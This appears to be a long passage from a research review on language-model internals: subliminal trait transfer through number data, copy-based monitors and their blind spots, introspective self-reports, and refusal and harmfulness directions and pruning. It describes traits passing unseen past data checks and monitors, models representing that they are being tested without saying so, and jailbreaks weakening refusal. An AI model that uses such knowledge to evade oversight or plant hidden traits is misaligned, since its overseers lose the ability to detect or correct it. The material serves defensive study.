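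Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. In simplified form, suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small step *ε*Δ_T. Let the matrix *J* describe how much each output changes with each weight, for whatever inputs the student will train on. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then differ from the student's by about *εJ*Δ_T. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction

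$$\Delta_S = J^{\top}(\varepsilon J \Delta_T)$$

and the overlap between the two steps is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. Unless the overlap is zero, a small enough step also makes the student better at whatever the teacher's step improved. The argument depends on both models having the same *J*. If they start with different weights, the overlap can be positive or negative.

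The theorem covers only one training step, and real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three meaningless outputs. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started with the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It then classified real digits with 55% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. About 78% of its training steps overlapped with the direction that improves digit recognition, though only slightly. When the researchers removed this overlap, accuracy fell to 10%.

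In language models, a shared starting point helps a lot but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small models on number lists and compared them with control students trained on unbiased numbers. Among the Pythia students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, the median increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were copies of the same model, but less than one point when they had different initial weights and had seen their training data in a different order. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its chosen numbers, copies of the same model had no consistent advantage.

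Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It was also sensitive to the prompt. The 50.4% for wolves fell to about 13% when they left out the system prompt that the student had seen in training. But the effect isn't limited to LoRA. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports the same for teachers whose trait came from steering.

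### Why reading the numbers doesn't help

The link between the trait and the numbers seems to come mostly from accidental connections in the weights. A learned association could also create a link, for instance if a model told to love cats wrote more nines because cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. The noise should have weakened an effect that depended on learned associations, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

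*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes how such connections could carry a trait. Telling the teacher to love an animal acts much like adding a steering direction to its activations. The direction has a meaning, but it also shifts which numbers the model chooses, in ways specific to that model. A student that learns to imitate the numbers learns a similar direction and acquires the preference with it.

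In a preliminary study, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers, without a teacher model, and changed the models' favourite animals just by choosing which numbers to leave out of the training objective. The most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. A reader therefore can't learn a general code linking numbers to owls, because a number's effect depends on the weights of the model that trains on it.

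The data still contain some traces. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies. In the Pythia models, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect, so counting how often each number appears could reveal that something is unusual. In the OLMo models, they kept only 5% to 36%. Counting also wouldn't reveal which trait is responsible.

A model's probabilities can reveal more than its answers. Blank and colleagues found that steering a model towards a trait made it better at predicting numbers from a teacher with that trait, most reliably when the teacher was a copy of the same model. Researchers can therefore use a copy to help detect a trait by having it score the data under different steering directions, rather than asking it what it notices. This requires a list of traits to test. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026)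 notes a similar limitation in existing prevention methods, which require developers to know the trait in advance. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that recovers a hidden trait from the data by optimizing a prompt, so detection may not always require a good guess about the trait beforehand.

### What a copy can be expected to catch

A copy of a model should be good at catching the model's occasional slips. If the model gets a question right in nine samples out of ten, a copy will probably disagree with the tenth. A copy should also do well where checking an answer takes less computation than finding it, as with a completed puzzle.

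A copy of the model will be much worse at catching mistakes that the model makes consistently. Qwen2.5-72B could pick "unilateralism" from a list but always wrote "isolationism", and a monitor that reads only the wrong answer has no list to choose from. GPT 5.4 rejected most false basketball scores, but researchers had made up those scores. A model's own errors are usually answers it considers probable, so a copy would probably reject fewer of them.

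Adding more copies helps less than a single copy's catch rate would suggest. Suppose that half of a model's errors are slips, of which a copy catches 90%, and half are consistent mistakes, of which it catches 20% (these figures are also invented). One copy catches 55% of all errors. A second copy raises the total only to 67.5%, because most of the remaining errors are consistent mistakes. If it also caught 55% of the remaining errors, the total would be about 80%.

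A different model is better as a monitor only if it makes different mistakes. In the word-naming study, models tended to fail on the same words, so they seem to share many weaknesses. A different monitor is also unlikely to catch subliminal traits if it only reads the data. A developer who has any model check lists of numbers before training on them may find nothing wrong and still end up with a student that has the teacher's trait.

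## How far can a model's reports about itself be trusted?

A developer can ask a model what it knows, why it gave an answer or what it tends to do. The model has to produce this self-report, so it can fail for the same reasons as anything else the model produces. A model that reports nothing may still be in the state the developer asked about, just as a model that fails to name a word may still recognize it. A fluent report is also weak evidence, because training data contains many descriptions people have written of their own thoughts, and a model can write similar ones without any access to its own states.

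The best-known human case involves epilepsy patients treated by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of these patients two pictures at once, a chicken claw that only his left hemisphere could see and a snow scene that only his right could see. He chose matching pictures, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow. Psychologists call this confabulation, a false account that the speaker believes.

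### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

A model's self-reports are usually hard to check because nobody knows the true answer. Grammar is a useful exception, because researchers can compare a model's answers to questions about grammar with the probabilities it assigns to sentences.

Hu and Levy found that a model's probabilities and its answers to questions agreed less as the questions moved further from predicting the next word. They suggest treating the probabilities as the model's competence, meaning what it knows about the language, and its answers as performance, which can fall short of competence. On this view, a model that wrongly calls a sentence ungrammatical may still have learned the rule.

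Agreement between the two measures wouldn't prove access, though, because a model's answers and probabilities could match simply by both being right. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared each model with others as well as with itself. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For a pair of sentences *S*₁ and *S*₂, the preference in a model's probabilities is

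$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They computed a second preference, Δ_meta, from the probabilities of the model's answers to questions such as which sentence is better English. If model A has privileged access to its own probabilities, its Δ_meta should correlate more strongly with its own Δ_direct than with model B's, even when B is nearly identical. Some pairs of models differed only in their random training seed.

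They found no such advantage. Models were fairly accurate by both methods, but the correlation between the two preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. They also found no advantage in a second experiment, in which models chose the better next word.

This is good evidence that a model's answers about grammar are not simply a readout of its probabilities, but weaker evidence that models have no privileged access at all, because a small advantage would be hard to see with correlations this low. The probability of a sentence also depends on how common its words are, which has no bearing on whether it is grammatical. This objection applies less to the experiment on next words. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

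### Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

The earlier study *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that models had an advantage over other models in predicting their own behaviour. The researchers asked models to predict a property of their answer to a hypothetical prompt, such as its second character, without writing out any reasoning. At first the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer, so the researchers fine-tuned each model on facts about its own behaviour. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same facts about the first.

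On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, correctly predicted Llama's behaviour only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o correctly predicted its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, and Llama correctly predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More training examples didn't close the gap between predicting oneself and predicting the other model. Training GPT-4o on another model's answers, without asking it any further questions about itself, changed its behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

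Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out internally what it would answer and then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a model can't work out a whole review before producing its first token. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", a habit that matters more to developers. Llama's predictions were 74.5% accurate, and GPT-4o's were 76.5% accurate.

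Song and colleagues object that the two models in each pair were very different, so each may have found its own behaviour easier to learn for reasons unrelated to introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour but prefers to call it self-modelling. A model that predicts its answer by computing it runs the same process twice and need not examine any state it was already in.

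In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices, using data that never described the habit. The models then called themselves risk-seeking. Models trained to write insecure code could likewise say that their code was insecure. Song and colleagues point out that the original training data may already link unsafe code with descriptions of unsafe code, so the model could describe the habit by association.

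That explanation doesn't work as well for a later experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey summarizes. They trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features of the options. The model could then report the weights with some accuracy without seeing its choices, and it could not have learned these random numbers from associations in earlier training. Lindsey also cites work in which a single learned steering vector made a model both take risks and describe itself as risk-seeking. The same change may therefore produce both the behaviour and the description, without the model examining its habits. Such a report could still be accurate and useful, but it might be wrong whenever something changed the behaviour but not the description.

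### Planting a concept in the activations

To test reports about a current state, researchers need to know what that state is. Lindsey solved this by creating it, in a procedure called concept injection:

1. Record a model's activations just before it answers a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference, *v*, represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it notices one and what it is about.
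3. Add *v* to the activations *h* at one layer while the model reads the question and answers, with a strength of *α*:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought and named the right concept. The report also had to come before any mention of the concept. Without this last condition, a trial could count as a success even if the model began "I am thinking about" and then wrote "bread" only because the injection made that word likely.

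At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The released Claude models made no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Base models did worse, with frequent false alarms and no net success.

Some of the failures show that a concept can affect a model's words without appearing in its report. In one case, after an injection of the concept "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

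*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. At its best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

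Some gap between detecting an injected concept and naming it is expected, because naming has far more possible answers than a yes/no question. The wrong answers are more informative than the gap, because a model with partial access to the concept should often have guessed something related. Instead, about 75% of the wrong concepts Qwen named were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that they name the right concept only because the injection makes them more likely to talk about it. They compare this with a 1977 theory by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up a plausible account of what it was.

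In another test, Lederman and Mahowald put the injected word into the model's own earlier turn. This improved Qwen's naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection by up to 11.4. They take the difference as evidence of separate mechanisms for naming and detection, but the evidence is weak because the model could now copy the right word from the conversation.

Their controls also suggest that some of the detections are not real. At one of the best settings, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, and it agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, the models were as likely to report an injection in another model as in themselves. Steering evidently makes a model more willing to say "yes" to strange questions, which Lindsey's ordinary control questions would not have shown. But at the best layers, the models still said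 "yes" more often when asked about an injection in themselves than to any of the control questions. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also mentions an objection from other researchers, who found that models can't reliably tell a change in their activations from a matching change in the text they read.

A model that reports no injection may still have detected one. Lederman and Mahowald read the intermediate layers as if they were the final one, as Theia Vogel did with the seahorse emoji. In trials where the models answered "no", the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed it. On control questions, injection lowered this ratio, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

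Training can also make such reports much more common. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning raised detection to up to 95.5%, with no false alarms. The models named 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in training. Lindsey's 20% therefore measures what models report by default, not the limit of what they could learn to report.

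### Disowning a planted word

In Lindsey's other main experiment, the model reads a sentence and has to say what word comes to mind, but the researcher prefills its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The researcher never mentions injected thoughts, but asks in the next turn whether the model meant to say that word. Claude Opus 4.1 typically says it was an accident.

The model could reach this verdict by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey therefore repeated the test, adding the concept of bread to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the prefilled word. Although the text was the same, the model disowned the word less often. Sometimes it invented a reason for having thought of bread, much as the split-brain patient explained the shovel. Adding an unrelated concept, or adding bread after the prefill,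 didn't have the same effect.

The model's verdict must therefore depend on its earlier activations as well as the words in the conversation. Lindsey interprets this as the model checking the word against a stored record of what it intended to say. But the injection may instead have changed the sentence's apparent topic, so that "bread" seemed to fit. Lindsey checked that models could still copy the sentence correctly, which rules out a misreading of its words but not a change in its apparent topic.

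On either interpretation, the report depends on an internal state and is still wrong, because the model claims a word that someone else wrote. The test worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the network, whereas Opus 4.1 detected injected thoughts best about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that models probably have several narrow mechanisms for different kinds of self-report. If so, good performance on one kind doesn't show that a model will be reliable on another.

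### When a probe finds an answer that the model doesn't give

Researchers can also use a probe to compare a model's answer with its activations, without planting anything. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) did this with questions about cause and effect. They trained a probe on questions whose text agreed with common sense, then used it on 80 questions whose text did not, such as one about a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The correct answer was the one the text supported. The probe found it at least 96.9% of the time in all eight models they tested, while the models' own yes/no answers were correct only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right answer but fall back on common sense when they reply.

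The scores don't fit that explanation very well. The common-sense answer to these questions is wrong, so a model that always fell back on it would score close to zero, but the models scored close to half. "Yes" was the right answer to 47.5% of the questions, so always answering "yes" would score 47.5%, which is what one of the models scored, and always answering "no" would score 52.5%, the top of the range. At least some of the models may just have been biased toward one answer.

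Ding and Zhang also acknowledge that the probe's labels partly overlapped with the format of the questions, so the probe may have learned to recognize the format. They therefore rely on their best-controlled set of items, which separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On that set, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B and the model's own answers were both right every time, so there was no gap between them.

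The form of the question had a large effect too. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% on the ordinary yes/no question and 98.8% when it chose between an arrow from the first event to the second and an arrow in the opposite direction. This resembles the advantage of recognition over open production, except that both formats here supply the answers. The two questions may also require different knowledge. If smoking prevents cancer, the arrow still runs from smoking to cancer, so a model can pick the right arrow even if it ignores the word "prevents".

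As with hidden factual knowledge, even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To find out, researchers have to change the information and see what happens to the output. Ding and Zhang tried this in three ways with Qwen2.5-7B:

- They removed the direction that separates questions of the form "does A cause B?" from "does B cause A?". This eliminated 96.3% of the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions, whereas removing a random direction had almost no effect.
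- They pushed the activations along that direction. The model's accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.
- They took questions the model had got wrong and replaced its whole activation at the last token with one from a matching common-sense question. This corrected 57.1% of 42 errors.

The first result suggests that the direction affects the model's predictions, and the second suggests that it doesn't control the answer by itself. For the third, the researchers made the replacement at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where the last token's activation almost fully determines the next word. They may therefore have just copied over the other question's answer, which wouldn't show that the model already had the right one.

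### Translating activations into text

A probe can find only what its makers trained it to look for. Some newer tools instead turn activations into ordinary text, so a developer can notice a state without having thought of it beforehand. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One copy, *V*, describes an activation *h* in words, and the other, *R*, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which in its simplest form is

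$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

This gives the descriptions a check that ordinary self-reports lack, because a description that leaves out too much will produce a poor reconstruction. But the training doesn't directly reward truth. A false detail can remain if it doesn't make the reconstruction worse, and the two copies could in principle come to use some words with meanings only they share. Because a language model writes the descriptions, they can also contain confabulations.

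Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative during training. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, which matters because the tool can produce plausible mistakes.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) offers an explanation for why models do not report some of their states. It finds that models can report and reason with a small set of representations, while a much larger amount of their processing is automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls this set the J-space. When asked what it is thinking about, Claude tends to name what is in the J-space and is less able to report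 other representations. If a probe detects information outside this set, there is little reason to expect the model to report it.

The link between the J-space and reports is partly built into the method, because the researchers find J-space representations by looking for concepts that the model is ready to put into words. The readings can also be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the method that groups similar activations and discards most of the groups that give poor readings.

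Developers increasingly need such tools because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

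## Does refusal training separate knowing what is harmful from producing it?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon. A model might refuse a request without having judged it harmful, and it might still be able to produce the content. Researchers have used steering and lesions to study what causes refusals.

### Four abilities

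Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, distinguish four abilities: detecting that a request is harmful, explaining why it is harmful, refusing it, and producing the harmful content. Detection is a form of recognition. The other three involve writing, but a refusal can be the same stock sentence every time, while an explanation has to fit the request and a harmful answer needs usable detail.

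In ordinary use, a model's refusals can fail to match what it recognizes as harmful. It might refuse a question about killing a computer process because of the word "killing", without really detecting harm. It might also detect harm and answer anyway. Work on modal aphasia suggests that a model that refuses to put something into words may still draw it.

### A direction for refusal and a direction for harm

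In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that controls refusal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this direction as the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, models stopped refusing harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

It was not clear whether the direction represented harm, refusal or both, because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this using harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. The model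 has processed the full instruction at both points.

When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they resembled those for other requests it accepted, including harmless ones. The activations therefore seem to reflect first whether the request is harmful and then what the model is about to do.

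Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and compared it with the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But the separation depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the two directions were most similar a little over a third of the way through the network and became less similar in later layers.

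Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates can't show whether the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a "reply inversion task". They described a request to the model, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for a word of agreement and a harmless one for a word of refusal. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

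| The user wants to | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changes the model's verdict both ways, which is better evidence than a probe could give. The bomb example suggests that adding the refusal direction pushes the model towards "No" whatever the request. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the verdict, since the model still says that a cake is harmless, but "No" happens to be the correct answer for a cake. The task shows that the two directions have different effects, but it doesn't show that the model's judgment of harm stays the same when someone adds the refusal direction.

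In a discussion of the paper, a reader raised the related objection that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it, so if adding the refusal direction produces a "No" here, the direction might not control refusal in the proper sense. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" mainly describes the direction's effect, which is to make the model write whatever words convey refusal in the context. They agreed that this may be shallower than a true refusal, and said it would be interesting to find out whether models represent the idea of declining at all. They also expected that if the question no longer asked for "No" or "Certainly", the model would sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No".

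The harmfulness signal is in some ways harder to disrupt than refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts written to defeat refusal (jailbreaks) weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. A detector built from this signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of one class of jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model fine-tuned to detect harmful content.

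### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

A direction in the activations shows what a model represents, but not which weights it needs to write a harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues looked for those weights by pruning. They first collected harmful answers from copies of each model in which they had disabled refusal. For each answer they computed the loss, *L*, which is the negative log-probability of the answer given the request, and scored every weight *W*:

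$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

The score estimates what would happen if the weight were zero. To a first approximation,

$$L(0) - L(W) \approx -W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = -I(W)$$

so a negative score means that removing the weight would raise the loss and make the harmful answer less likely. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.02, to invent an example, has a score of −0.01, and removing it should raise the loss by about 0.01. Many pruning methods ignore the sign. Orgad and colleagues kept it, because otherwise they would also have removed weights that work against harmful answers.

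Some of the weights that support harmful answers also support everything else a model writes. The researchers therefore scored the weights again on ordinary, harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and protected the ones that mattered most. If *S*_harm(*q*) is the top fraction *q* of weights for harmful answers and *S*_benign(*p*) is the top fraction *p* for harmless ones, they pruned the set difference

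$$S(p, q) = S_{\text{harm}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{benign}}(p)$$

This came to about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model. Harmful output fell sharply in all three models tested (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B), while scores on general benchmarks dropped only slightly, with the largest drop in instruction following.

Two controls show that the choice of weights matters. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model changed almost nothing. Pruning the next-ranked weights instead of the top ones reduced harmful production, but by less. The method can't isolate every ability, however. When Orgad and colleagues tried to prune the weights for answering trivia questions, harmful production declined along with trivia performance.

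The weights are largely shared between types of harm. The researchers chose weights using examples of one type, such as malware, excluding any that overlapped with a second type. They then pruned those weights and tested the model on the second type. Pruning the weights chosen for malware also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. This is hard to explain if each type of harmful answer has its own mechanism. The types could share a mechanism for producing harmful content, but a shared mechanism for complying with requests that the model has learned to refuse would explain the result about as well.

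The effect is less complete than the main results suggest. On a separate set of harmful requests, with refusal disabled as thoroughly as the researchers could manage, Llama's score for harmful content fell only by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What survived the pruning

Orgad and colleagues then measured all four abilities before and after pruning. Another language model graded the explanations from 1 to 5. All figures except the refusal rates come from tests with refusal disabled.

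| | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content produced (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

After pruning, the models could still explain harm fairly well and recognized nearly all harmful requests, but Llama also called 32% of harmless requests harmful. This looks more like a lower threshold for saying "yes" than a loss of the ability to tell the two apart (*d*′). If Llama's *d*′ had stayed at its original value of about 4.4, lowering the threshold enough to produce that many false alarms would have raised its detection rate to almost exactly 100%, which matches the observed rate. But with the rate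 so close to its maximum, a moderate fall in *d*′ would hardly show. Qwen never called a harmful request harmless, and gave neither answer for the 10% of harmful requests it failed to label harmful.

These abilities were also hard to see until the researchers disabled refusal. In normal use, the pruned Qwen model refused 91% of the time when asked only whether a request was harmful, and both models refused nearly every request for an explanation. A content moderator using such a model would benefit little from its remaining ability to detect harm.

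Pruning also impaired responses to harmless requests on nearby topics. Llama refused 2% of ordinary questions about financial advice before pruning and 70% afterwards. The Qwen models still answered most of them, but often apologized first. Orgad and colleagues think this happens because models have learned to refuse some requests about money, such as those about insider trading, so the pruned weights also help produce legitimate answers on the subject.

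To find out whether the knowledge was gone, the researchers fine-tuned the pruned models on a small set of harmful examples. The models regained much of their ability to produce harmful content. Since the examples were too few to teach them many new facts, most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning. But some answers had the format of a harmful answer without any usable content, and one model condemned a genocide when asked for a poem praising it.

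### Which of the abilities doubly dissociate?

Orgad and colleagues claim a double dissociation between harmful production and refusal. Pruning that targeted harmful production impaired it but left refusal intact. Pruning that targeted refusal cut Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 85% to 6%, and the model readily produced harmful content.

This pattern alone would be weak evidence. A refusal contains no harmful content, so in ordinary use a model that refuses more will produce less of it. A single tendency to comply could raise one score and lower the other, and Dunn and Kirsner warned that such a process can mimic a double dissociation. Stronger evidence is that harmful production stayed low even when the researchers disabled refusal. The pruned models then often wrote repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable answer, which reluctance to comply wouldn't cause. Refusal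 also depended on a few consecutive layers, while no similarly short stretch of layers accounted for harmful production.

The paper's appendix doesn't show a double dissociation between production and detection, which would require a lesion that impairs detection and spares production. The researchers couldn't find such a lesion in Llama. As they pruned more of the weights for detection, the model's detection, trivia scores and coherence declined together.

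In Qwen2.5-14B, pruning for detection made the model answer "no" to everything, so it missed all the harmful requests and passed all the harmless ones. This could be a bias towards that word. The model still explained well why requests were harmful, scoring 4.5 out of 5, although asking for such an explanation already implies that the request is harmful. Its average on a set of reasoning benchmarks, some of which use yes/no questions, fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The pruning may also have impaired production, since the score for harmful content dropped from 0.17 to 0.07.

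The evidence for production and detection is therefore a single dissociation, with the usual weakness that a yes/no verdict is much easier than a detailed answer. Two other results make it stronger than most single dissociations. The model mostly kept its ability to explain why the same requests are harmful, which also requires writing at length. It also mostly kept its general skills, which rules out broad damage to writing. But explaining may still be the easier task, because an explanation of why malware is dangerous doesn't need the detail that working malware does.

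Refusal and detection are less independent than the two directions suggest. After the researchers pruned the weights for refusal, Llama called 39% of harmless requests harmful, and Qwen missed 37% of the harmful ones. A more destructive way of pruning refusal left Qwen writing fluent but mistaken explanations. For example, it objected to a request about distributing pirated software by saying that the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous.

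The sets of weights for the four abilities barely overlapped, with no two sharing more than about 3% of their combined weights. Yet pruning one set often affected another ability, so separate lists of top-ranked weights are poor evidence of separate mechanisms. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful production, and they find that a model with only those weights left doesn't work at all.

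### What alignment training changes

Harmful production is easier to prune from models that have had alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model safe and helpful. Orgad and colleagues could reduce it by up to 92% in the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B and up to 48% in the base model while losing at most five percentage points of accuracy on trivia.

Saved versions of OLMo-3 7B from successive stages of training show when this change happens. With refusal disabled and trivia accuracy allowed to fall by at most ten points, pruning reduced harmful production by 39% after supervised fine-tuning, 94% after training on preferences between answers, and 96% after reinforcement learning. The reduction was only 40% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training. The researchers propose that training first teaches the model to refuse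 while leaving its ability to produce harmful content mostly unchanged, and that later training concentrates this ability in fewer weights.

The order of events fits this account, but each later version of OLMo has also had more training of every kind. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the cause of the change would require a controlled experiment. The Qwen base models complicate the comparison, because they had no official alignment training and pruning still reduced their harmful production by more than 90%. They already refused some requests, so their pretraining data may have included examples of refusal.

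These experiments also measure how well producing harmful content separates from trivia, which is not the same as how well it separates from detecting or explaining harm. The researchers tested detection and explanation only in post-trained models. Base models may therefore already have the same split between knowing what is harmful and producing it, and alignment training may only make that split easier to find.

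Models seem to represent harmfulness before they learn to refuse. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that harmfulness directions from late in pretraining can steer the finished chat model modestly, while directions from any stage of post-training steer it much more effectively. One interpretation is that post-training connects an existing representation of harm to the model's behavior. The post also warns that such directions can pick up superficial features of wording, so it is important to test them on text unlike the examples that produced them.

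### Registering harm while writing it

If a model can represent harm without refusing, developers could try to strengthen the connection between representing harm and refusing. Chua and colleagues tried this with HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. They first checked whether a model represents harm while writing a harmful answer, not only while reading the request.

Chua and colleagues averaged the model's activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer. They obtained a second harmfulness direction by subtracting the average for harmless answers from the average for harmful ones, and a second refusal direction by subtracting the average for harmful answers from the average for refusals. For some prompts that the model had failed to refuse, the harm signal was weak while the model read the prompt but strong once it began to answer. They conclude that the model recognizes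 what it is writing but fails to turn this into a refusal.

The conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The new direction is defined as whatever distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones, so a harmful answer will score high on it almost automatically. The direction might track the topic of the text, or the act of producing it, without any judgment that the text is harmful. Recognition is more plausible because the direction resembles the one from the prompt, where the model is only reading.

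HARC fine-tunes the model so that both signals are strong for harmful requests. Let *p*_harm be the cosine similarity between the activations and the harmfulness direction, *p*_ref the same for the refusal direction, and *m* the strength that the training aims for. The loss for a harmful request is

$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose *m* is 0.3, *p*_harm is 0.4 and *p*_ref is 0.1 (invented values). The harm signal is already above *m*, so it adds nothing to the loss. The refusal signal is 0.2 below *m*, so training strengthens it. For harmless requests, training pushes both signals down to zero or below. The same rules apply to the signals in the answer. The full method also trains the model on written refusals and penalizes changes in how it responds to harmless requests.

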